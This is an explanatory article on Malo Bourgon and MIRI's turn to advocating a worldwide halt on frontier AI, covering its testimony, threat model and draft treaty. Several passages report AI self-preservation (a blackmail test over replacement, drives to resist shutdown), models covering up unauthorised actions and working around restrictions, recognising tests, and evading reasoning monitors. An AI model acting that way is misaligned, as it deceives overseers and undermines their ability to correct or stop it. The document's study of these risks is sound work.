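# Malo Bourgon and MIRI's turn to public advocacy for halting frontier AI

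## Why did MIRI put advocacy ahead of research, and what was Bourgon's part?

Malo Bourgon is the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for technical research into the safety of advanced AI. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and now puts policy and public communication ahead of research. It argues for an internationally agreed halt to training more capable general AI systems, while existing AI stays in use. Bourgon became chief executive during that change and wrote the document that explains it.

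MIRI's earlier work was on alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match what their makers intend. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system on huge amounts of data (a training run), then test it to find out what it does. MIRI fears superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task (Bourgon's texts from this period say "smarter-than-human AI"). It expects that humans would go extinct if they lost control of such a system, meaning that it pursued its own goals and people could no longer correct or stop it. MIRI wants governments to act on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because it thinks companies will reach superintelligence by improving these systems.

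Bourgon's career at MIRI was mostly administrative. According to his official MIRI biography, *Malo Bourgon*, he had just earned an engineering master's from the University of Guelph when he joined in 2012. He worked as a program management analyst, then as chief operating officer. MIRI made him chief executive on a trial basis in February 2023, made the change official in June and announced it in October. According to a profile by the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Malo Bourgon*, he is on the think tank's executive committee for AI-NC3 (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications).

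### The plans MIRI had already dropped

MIRI had reversed itself before, and more sharply than in its turn to advocacy. Bourgon recounts the history in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which he published in January 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the alignment problem and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

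From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", mathematical research on what it means for a system to have goals, reason and make decisions. In 2017 it started alignment projects that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that these projects had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up why it thought the world's position was so bad.

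MIRI began public advocacy before it had much faith in it. In the discussion under *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (October 2023), a staff member recalled that MIRI had joined the calls to stop building toward human-level AI by late December 2022, mostly on principle and for want of a better idea, and that it became optimistic about policy in 2023. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, added that MIRI had long preferred to say little in public about how powerful AI could become, for fear of exciting people into building it faster. By 2023, AI had attracted so much money and attention that many at MIRI no longer thought silence helped.

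### What Bourgon argued in January 2024

The update sets three objectives. The first, policy, is to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second is communications, which Bourgon describes as support for the first. The last is research, where MIRI would keep funding some alignment work and research that helps policy and communications, though Bourgon expected those two objectives to take priority. In a May 2024 follow-up on communications strategy, MIRI put the goal more bluntly, as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

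The halt described in the update would last until people understand these systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. Bourgon says in a note that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

He attributes the new order of priorities to two changes of mind. MIRI had always thought an international agreement would be very hard to reach and enforce, so it used to put more hope in a technical solution. That hope had now shrunk. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, were better than some at MIRI had expected, which made them think it more plausible that dangerous AI needed few or no further breakthroughs. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. MIRI also thought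 alignment research had made little progress relative to what such systems would require.

Meanwhile, the public turned out to be easier to talk to than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", which argued that governments should shut the work down altogether. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team later wrote in its newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon also counts his own invitation to a US Senate forum that year as a sign of this openness. Duleba plausibly explains MIRI's surprise by saying that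 its staff had spent years arguing with people in tech, who tended to shrug the arguments off, and had assumed everyone else would too.

A shortage of money does not seem to have contributed to the decision. MIRI had about $20 million in reserve in October 2023, and in December 2024 it still reported just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024).

Bourgon wants governments to adopt, at minimum, the proposal in Yudkowsky's TIME article, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs under an international agreement that governments enforce. If there is too little political will for that, he wants an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field if policymakers later decide they must. This fallback is important to his case because it gives the advocacy some value even if governments refuse a moratorium today. A serious accident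 short of extinction might change their minds, and he would like the groundwork to exist by then.

### Is the least bad plan a good enough reason?

Bourgon writes that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to. It is reasonable to choose the plan with the best odds, even when all the odds are poor.

He compares plans for humanity, but MIRI had to decide what its own staff should do. It had 28 employees in 2024, according to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Even if an agreement between governments is the world's best hope, MIRI could be the wrong organisation to work on it. One of its staff nearly conceded this in October 2023, writing that direct discussions with policymakers were "pretty far outside of our area of expertise" and that broad public communication might suit MIRI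 better. The update's one real piece of evidence that MIRI is good at public communication is the reception of Yudkowsky's article and interviews.

The page views, the question at a press briefing and the signatures on a one-sentence statement show that people had begun to take the risk seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt. The statement did not ask for one, and three of its signatories ran companies that were building frontier AI. Bourgon seems aware of this, since he says public opinion would have to shift further before the world changes course.

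The other half of the comparison, the pessimism about alignment, got the most pushback on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. One commenter thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. If so, MIRI's failure shows little about what others might find. The commenter compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when the field looked stuck because nearly all physicists held the same wrong idea of absolute rest, and then advanced very fast.

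Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, remembered it as overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and suspected that it was now overconfident in the opposite direction. He thought MIRI could lose the credibility it needed for any other warning if alignment research then seemed to succeed, even if it hadn't. But he also put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, with a similar chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded, and thought these risks more than justified something like a pause.

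So one can support a halt without sharing MIRI's pessimism, but it is harder to justify moving MIRI's own people out of alignment research without it. A MIRI staff member who replied to Dai acknowledged that he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

### Who decides at MIRI

Bourgon wrote the strategy, but Soares and Yudkowsky had at least as much to do with its direction. When Bourgon became chief executive, Soares moved to the new post of president, kept his board seat and was to continue playing a central part in setting MIRI's vision and strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said was to reflect the large influence his views already had on its strategic direction. Bourgon had no seat on the board. MIRI reserves "director" for board members, so his title is CEO instead of executive director,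 the usual title at US nonprofits.

The three also disagreed about which technical research was worth doing, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget, on top of what MIRI funded as an organisation.

Bourgon gained authority over how MIRI ran and a larger say in its direction. Soares said the appointment mostly recognised existing practice, since Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for years. He also thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use the political openings that had appeared. Bourgon himself wrote mainly about morale. He said Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they favoured and showed their despair openly, which was hard on an organisation when it came from both its chief executive and its founder. He hoped he could "rally the troops" where Soares had struggled to.

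Given the dates, it would be wrong to credit or blame Bourgon for the turn itself. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the 2017 programme in 2020, MIRI was calling for a stop by the end of 2022, and Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article. Bourgon turned a mood and a series of media appearances into an order of priorities, then hired and organised for it. Some of the bleakest views in the update are not his, either. For example, he attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky the belief that humans should find ways to enhance their intelligence before attempting alignment.

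The arrangement has mostly lasted. The tax return for 2024 lists Yudkowsky as chair, Soares as president and Bourgon as chief executive. In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed Soares and Bourgon in the same posts. The board members were Soares, Yudkowsky, Blake Borgeson, Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans, so Bourgon was still not on the board. The page did not name a chair or mention the three research budgets, and it is unclear whether those budgets still exist.

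### The dissent in the notes

MIRI printed one objection in the update, under the heading "Lisa comments". The note gives no surname, but the acknowledgements thank a Lisa Thiergart, the research manager MIRI had hired in 2023 to run its research staff.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought its strength over the longer term was research, and she wanted more empirical researchers. She proposed directing the research toward regulation, with work on safety standards, measurement-based regulation, and technical arguments that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies. She thought such arguments were scarcer than philosophical ones for the general public. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building an academic consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation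 within one to three years.

Bourgon does not answer her in the text. MIRI did go on to do much of the research she had asked for, though public communication remained a higher priority. In 2024 it set up what became its Technical Governance Team, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as the first members, to study the technical side of regulation and advise policymakers. In its tax return for that year, signed in November 2025, MIRI described its research as work "in service of AI governance goals".

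### Could the pivot do harm?

One reader of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would "probably fail at having much of a political influence" and would only discourage people from doing technical research. No reply from MIRI appears there. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another participant, who was not speaking for MIRI, replied that people should do what they think works and should not feign hope to keep others working. He said he also found the news demoralising but intended to carry on.

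The reply is right about honesty, but it does not address the harm the plan could do. Bourgon all but concedes the first half of the prediction when he calls success very unlikely. If the second half is also true, the plan does some damage to its main alternative in exactly the cases where it fails, and ranking plans by their chance of success does not account for that damage. However, a halt would give alignment researchers more time, which Bourgon says is what their work most lacks. Nobody in these discussions had figures for how many people MIRI's pessimism has driven away from the field or alarmed into joining it.

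The campaign's tone also drew criticism, nearly all of it about a line in the TIME article where Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how far governments must be ready to go to enforce a moratorium, but the phrase was easy to quote on its own and mock. Asked about it in October 2023, Duleba said that MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it and would probably have reworded it to make the meaning clearer. "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake," she wrote, and she took some of the blame because she had helped edit the draft before joining the staff. She was referring to the wording and did not withdraw the policy. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who had heard Bourgon on a Politico podcast found him grounded and reasonable, and hoped he would nudge Yudkowsky toward the same style.

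### How much the law holds MIRI back

Both Duleba and Bourgon said that MIRI's legal status restricted its policy work. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much it can spend on lobbying, including staff time. MIRI has chosen to have its limit set by a fixed formula, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. At most a quarter of this allowance can go to "grassroots" lobbying, which tries to influence legislation through public opinion.

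MIRI's spending for 2024 came to $6,508,698, which gives

$$\$225{,}000 + 0.05 \times (\$6{,}508{,}698 - \$1{,}500{,}000) \approx \$475{,}435.$$

| Year | Lobbying allowance | What MIRI spent on lobbying | Share used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $427,858 | $232,701 | 54% |
| 2024 | $475,435 | $56,933 | 12% |

MIRI reported spending all of its 2024 lobbying money on direct lobbying of legislators and none on grassroots lobbying. That was the first full year of its policy-first strategy, yet its lobbying spending fell by three quarters. MIRI may have seemed closer to the limit when Duleba cited it in October 2023, since it used more than half of its allowance that year. But the limit cannot explain the fall in 2024, when MIRI left most of its allowance unspent. The limit also doesn't cover most of what MIRI now does, because arguing in public that AI could kill everyone is lobbying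 only if it aims at particular legislation.

A commenter pointed out in 2023 that MIRI could set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), a status that allows far more lobbying. Duleba thought MIRI was unlikely to create a policy division of any kind. She preferred to give technical advice to allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy, which she considered a fair use of MIRI's resources.

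## What did he tell the US Senate in 2023, and does the argument hold?

On 6 December 2023, a month before he published MIRI's new strategy, Bourgon took part in the US Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to prepare Congress to legislate on AI. Axios reported that the sessions took place behind closed doors, so the public record consists mostly of written statements and remarks to the press.

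Fifteen outside experts submitted statements, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office. They included Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan; Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness; and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. Attendees told the Washington Examiner, for *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, that the panel was clearly split over the size of the danger. Some were convinced that AI could threaten human existence, while others doubted that AI of that kind would arrive soon. In a mild comment to the paper, Bourgon said people generally acknowledged that AI already posed problems that needed attention.

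His *Written statement* (2023) for the senators, dated 29 November, was much starker. In the five pages he was allowed, he explained why he expected people to lose control of very capable general AI, what would ultimately prevent this, and what Congress could do first. In a note to the online version, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he added that one of his main points at the forum was that the coming systems were different and that the playbook of the last fifty years would not work for them.

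### The argument, step by step

Bourgon began by forecasting that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks. He admitted that the timing was hard to predict, but said a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and potentially within a few years. The forecast has held up well. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. By November he was describing AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

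Bourgon also argued that progress would not stop at the human level. When researchers automate a task such as chess, AI usually passes the best humans quickly and for good. He expected the same for scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Chess is a favorable example for his argument, because a program can play millions of games against itself and every game has a clear result. Persuasion and political strategy give slower and less clear feedback, so AI might improve at them more slowly. But Bourgon's argument only requires that humans be far below the best possible performance at these tasks, which seems very likely.

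His next point was that developers "grow" AI systems more than they build them. Training adjusts trillions of numbers, and nobody can use those numbers to explain why the system behaves as it does. He thought aligning these systems' goals with human goals would require, at minimum, a deep understanding of the systems. In May 2026, he told Spencer Greenberg on the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* that this lack of understanding was still the core of his case.

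The record since 2023 mostly supports him here. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could make AI safer within 6 to 18 months. The team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

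Even so, Bourgon's phrase "no real understanding" is now too strong. Anthropic can translate some of a model's internal activity into text and uses such tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Partial understanding might be enough to catch a system misbehaving, even if nobody knows how to design one that never misbehaves. Bourgon doubts this is good enough for superintelligence. He told Greenberg that many current safety methods look like papering over the problems developers know how to see.

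He told the senators that MIRI believed humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and that doing so might take several generations of research. He offered little evidence for this beyond MIRI's own experience. There is more evidence now. Lindsey writes that Claude (Anthropic's AI model) and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, about unintended actions Claude took during tests and internal use, some of which affected real websites. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and Anthropic called the impact minimal.

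These incidents show that current alignment methods are unreliable, but not that the problem will take generations to solve. Amodei, whose company published much of this evidence, still thinks developers can build AI safely.

Bourgon concluded from all this that if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything like their current understanding, they will lose control of it, and that the most likely result is human extinction. This is the biggest step in his argument, and the one his statement supports least. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also noted that humans have wiped out many species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. The comparison explains how an indifferent AI could kill everyone, but not why an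 AI that people had trained would end up with goals that conflict so badly with theirs.

### What he added in 2025

Bourgon filled part of this gap in November 2025, when he told Canadian MPs about "convergent instrumental drives", aims that help with almost any task (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). A system with a goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot finish the task once someone has shut it down. It also has reason to acquire resources, which make most goals easier to reach, and to resist changes to its goals, because it is unlikely to achieve the old goal once it has a new one. So a system could resist being shut down even if nobody had trained it to value its own survival.

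This reasoning applies to systems that pursue goals consistently. In 2026 researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* asked whether AI might instead fail by being "a hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If advanced systems mostly fail that way, people should expect accidents, perhaps terrible ones, rather than a sustained struggle for control. The cover-ups that Lindsey mentions fit Bourgon's picture better, since hiding something serves a purpose, but they still fall far short of a lasting plan.

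Bourgon told the MPs that these drives had been theoretical ten years earlier and were now starting to appear in tests. One MP, Luc Thériault, had just described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 learned that its developers would replace it and tried to blackmail an engineer to prevent this. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said the point of the exercise was to have something "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The experiment shows that a model can behave this way in a situation built to elicit it, but not how often it would elsewhere. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because nobody wanted them to happen.

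He also warned that models increasingly recognise tests. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour during that test is weak evidence of how it will behave at other times. Developers take this problem seriously, and Anthropic has revised Petri, its automated testing tool, to make the scenarios more realistic.

Developers also often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out while it works, but this check is getting weaker. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend supports Bourgon's case more than the blackmail story does, because if more capable systems are also harder to check, developers might get no clear warning before they lose control.

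Bourgon does not rest his case on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal, though critics sometimes attribute that weaker argument to him. He told Greenberg that the thesis is only a reply to the assumption that a smarter mind must be a kinder one. It does not imply anything about which goals a particular training method will produce.

### How likely does he think disaster is?

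Bourgon stated his conclusion with varying confidence within five pages. He wrote in a heading that a loss-of-control scenario "will result", but further down he wrote that loss of control was "the likely outcome" unless the world put strong checks on AI development.

His estimates in 2026 were lower still. *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned*, by Owens Pierre, reports that at a Yale event that April he said his estimate of the chance of extinction from superintelligence varied between 25% and 75%. A month later he told Greenberg that he put the chance of disaster at 75% or more on some days and at 25% on more optimistic ones. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely on optimistic days does not believe that loss of control "will result". The heading may partly reflect the views of his colleagues at MIRI, several of whom helped him draft the statement.

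He does not think the exact number matters much, because nobody would want to board a plane that had a 25% chance of crashing. This is a good reply to anyone who would accept the risk as it stands. But the lower figure changes what he has to prove. If disaster were certain, almost any halt with a chance of working would be better than carrying on. At 25%, the case for a halt depends on how much of the risk it would remove, what people would give up for it, and whether more careful development could reduce the risk as much.

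Bourgon told the Canadian MPs that Amodei also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. On Bourgon's better days, the two men roughly agree about the odds, but they still disagree about a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can make the risk very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The two men disagree mainly about whether developers can reduce the risk while they keep building, and whether a halt is possible at all.

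### What he asked Congress to do

Bourgon made three groups of requests, on domestic regulation, an international coalition, and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Each group contained modest first steps and a much larger goal.

| Area | First steps | End goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic regulation | Make companies test for dangerous capabilities and report the results; let the AI Safety Institute stop development in a national security emergency; clarify who is liable for harm; fund research on testing | A new federal office that monitors AI risks and licenses frontier AI development |
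| International coalition | Study whether powerful chips should stay in large data centres where governments can enforce rules; fund research on how to verify what a computing cluster is doing | A coalition of states that neither build nor allow smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe, and that deny advanced chips to states outside it |
| Compute | Set up a registry of advanced chips, with their location, owner and use; give the Commerce Department more money to enforce export controls | All frontier AI hardware in a limited number of monitored clusters, under the same rules for every member and with no exception for governments or militaries |

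The first steps would not have halted anything. A senator could support a chip registry or mandatory testing without believing that AI might kill everyone, which made these requests easier to grant. The end goals depend much more on Bourgon's argument, because they would require the United States, including its armed forces, to give up a technology in which it led the world.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it was unclear whether they had to run any. Bourgon pointed out in a footnote that a duty to report without a duty to test gives companies a reason not to test. He also considered voluntary commitments inadequate, since companies had an almost irresistible financial incentive to keep building more capable models.

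Bourgon told Canadian MPs in 2025 that liability was a useful tool but would not remove the incentive to race toward superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

### How Omaar and Bengio differed

Hodan Omaar, then a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, told the senators nearly the opposite. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought halting physics research over the possibility would have been misguided.

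The comparison shows that alarming predictions can be wrong, but physicists had strong reasons to dismiss this one. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a comparable reason to dismiss the danger from superintelligence, and Omaar herself called AI safety research nascent.

She still proposed preparing for the risk, through an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, and plan a response in case someone built it. Bourgon would presumably object that the tests might detect it too late. But his coalition would need a similar definition and tests, since states cannot enforce a ban on smarter-than-human AI without some way to tell which systems are likely to violate it.

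Bengio's views were much closer to Bourgon's. In his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he agreed that nobody knew how to align advanced AI and that people might lose control of it. He was more careful about the odds, calling catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He also explained better than Bourgon how an AI could acquire dangerous goals. For example, a system trained with rewards might come to value the reward itself and seize control to supply its own.

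He mainly proposed that developers should have to prove a potentially dangerous system was safe before they fully trained or deployed it, much as a drug company must with a new medicine. Governments could stop development, and regulators would have a switch to shut down an unsafe system. That switch is narrower than MIRI's later "off switch", which could stop the whole field.

Bengio and Bourgon disagreed most about what to build. Bengio wanted several democracies to fund non-profit frontier AI labs, partly so that well-aligned AI could help defend people against rogue systems, but said this must not set off a race while the control problem remained unsolved. Bourgon's coalition would not build smarter-than-human AI at all until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. Bengio's labs could create the danger they are meant to guard against if alignment is as far off as MIRI believes,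 but if it is closer, Bourgon's plan could leave democracies without a defence against anyone who cheats.

### Where the domestic requests stand in December 2026

Bourgon had hoped to build on the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced weeks before the forum. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department wanted it to test AI systems under voluntary agreements with companies, far short of the power to stop development that Bourgon had asked for. In April 2026 he told Owens Pierre that the administration had some understanding of how powerful AI could be but did not appreciate the risk.

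On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside audits go a little beyond the promises Bourgon criticised in 2023, but the accord is still voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

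Amodei's essay of November 2026 comes closer to Bourgon's original requests. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI and include measures to slow progress at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give Bourgon versions of two of his main domestic requests, compulsory testing and a power to stop dangerous projects. But Bourgon wanted such measures as steps toward a ban on smarter-than-human AI, whereas Amodei wants them so that companies can keep building it more safely.

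Congress has not acted on either man's proposals. Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that US legislation on AI had largely stalled by the end of November. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's ideas were received coldly outside Anthropic. The prospects for legislation may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Their leaders have also called for a bill, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

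## How does he think a halt could be agreed and enforced?

Bourgon thinks it does little good for one country or company to stop alone, so even a willing Congress could not give him what he ultimately wants. On 26 November 2025 he told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that when one developer slows down, the others can still build the dangerous system. Six months later he told Greenberg that if Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopped, a less cautious company would take the lead.

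He asked fairly little of Canada, where he grew up. He wanted its politicians to say openly that the race to superintelligence is far too dangerous, and to start an international conversation about ending it. He said the House could also ask the heads of AI companies to testify under oath about the danger. He left it to diplomats to say whether the United Nations, the OECD or some other body should host the talks.

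Bourgon told the MPs that he wanted to stop only the race to AI that exceeds humans in every way. People could keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery, and he supported the Genesis Mission, a US executive order to speed up science with AI. He again argued for an off switch, but admitted that "branding is hard" because the switch would not turn off all AI.

### What the draft agreement contains

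That same month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty with a commentary on each article. The team thanks Bourgon, who is not an author, for feedback and notes that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse the result. But he described the treaty to the MPs and to Greenberg as MIRI's first sketch of a halt.

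The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, since most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The two governments would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the rules.

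The main rules limit how much computation developers can use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They propose these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
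- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Developers can use at most 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but nobody could legally train a new one on that scale.

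To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor their use, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun some of the work that owners declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

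If a country were suspected of hiding a site, the council could order a "challenge inspection", and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. So the draft agreement keeps the policy behind Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes but adds conditions.

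### What 16 chips can do

Suppose each H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second during training, which is roughly 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The time that 16 of them need to reach the monitored range is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 4\times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 18\ \text{days}.$$

A small unregistered cluster would need about 18 days to do a training run large enough to require monitoring, and 100 times as long, about five years, to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and get 7.3 days and two years. On either assumption, the cluster's owner could secretly do a run that should have been monitored, but would have to wait years to finish a banned one.

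Larger hidden clusters are more of a problem. The times below use the slower speed, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Can governments find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
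| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

A thousand hidden chips could break the ban within a month, and governments might not find them, but the resulting model would be similar in scale to ones people could already download in 2025. A training run 100 times larger would take the same chips about eight years. Setting the limit well below the frontier is a good idea because it gives inspectors time to catch cheats before they can train a dangerous model.

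A cheater could also spread training over many small clusters. Ten groups of 15 chips would need only about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they could train one model together efficiently. The draft agreement counts chips that work together as a single cluster, and it restricts research into this kind of distributed training. But inspectors would still have to notice that the groups were connected.

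### Can a law ban something nobody can define?

Antoine Guilmain, a technology lawyer who testified alongside Bourgon, said he could not define superintelligence. He asked whether Parliament should deal with the AI systems that already exist or put a moratorium on a technology it cannot define, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Bourgon replied that countries can have both problems at once. He said a machine that can do human thinking in general differs in kind from earlier technologies because it could automate the process of automation.

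This explains why superintelligence might deserve special treatment, but not what a lawmaker should ban. Under the draft agreement, which answers that question better, the law would treat any unauthorised training run above the limit as an attempt to build a superintelligence. Inspectors could then count chips and operations without having to recognise a superintelligence or settle what intelligence is.

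Guilmain's objection is stronger against the draft agreement's restrictions on research. Governments would ban or monitor work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the technical body would decide what that covers. A scientist could therefore know how many FLOP an experiment used and still not know whether it was legal.

### What people would give up

Bourgon says the benefits lost to a halt weigh on him. He also considers the slowdown of nuclear power a tragedy, so he doesn't assume restraint is always wise. But he argues that people could keep improving specialised tools, and that nobody will enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if it kills everyone.

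A halt would probably sacrifice more benefits than his examples suggest. He told the MPs that the same system that serves as an expert biologist can also find weaknesses in software. If much of the progress in medicine comes from general systems like this, a halt would delay that progress too, even with exceptions for medical AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several downsides, including the loss of beneficial AI, the loss of the American lead, and losses to industry and financial markets.

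### Would states cheat?

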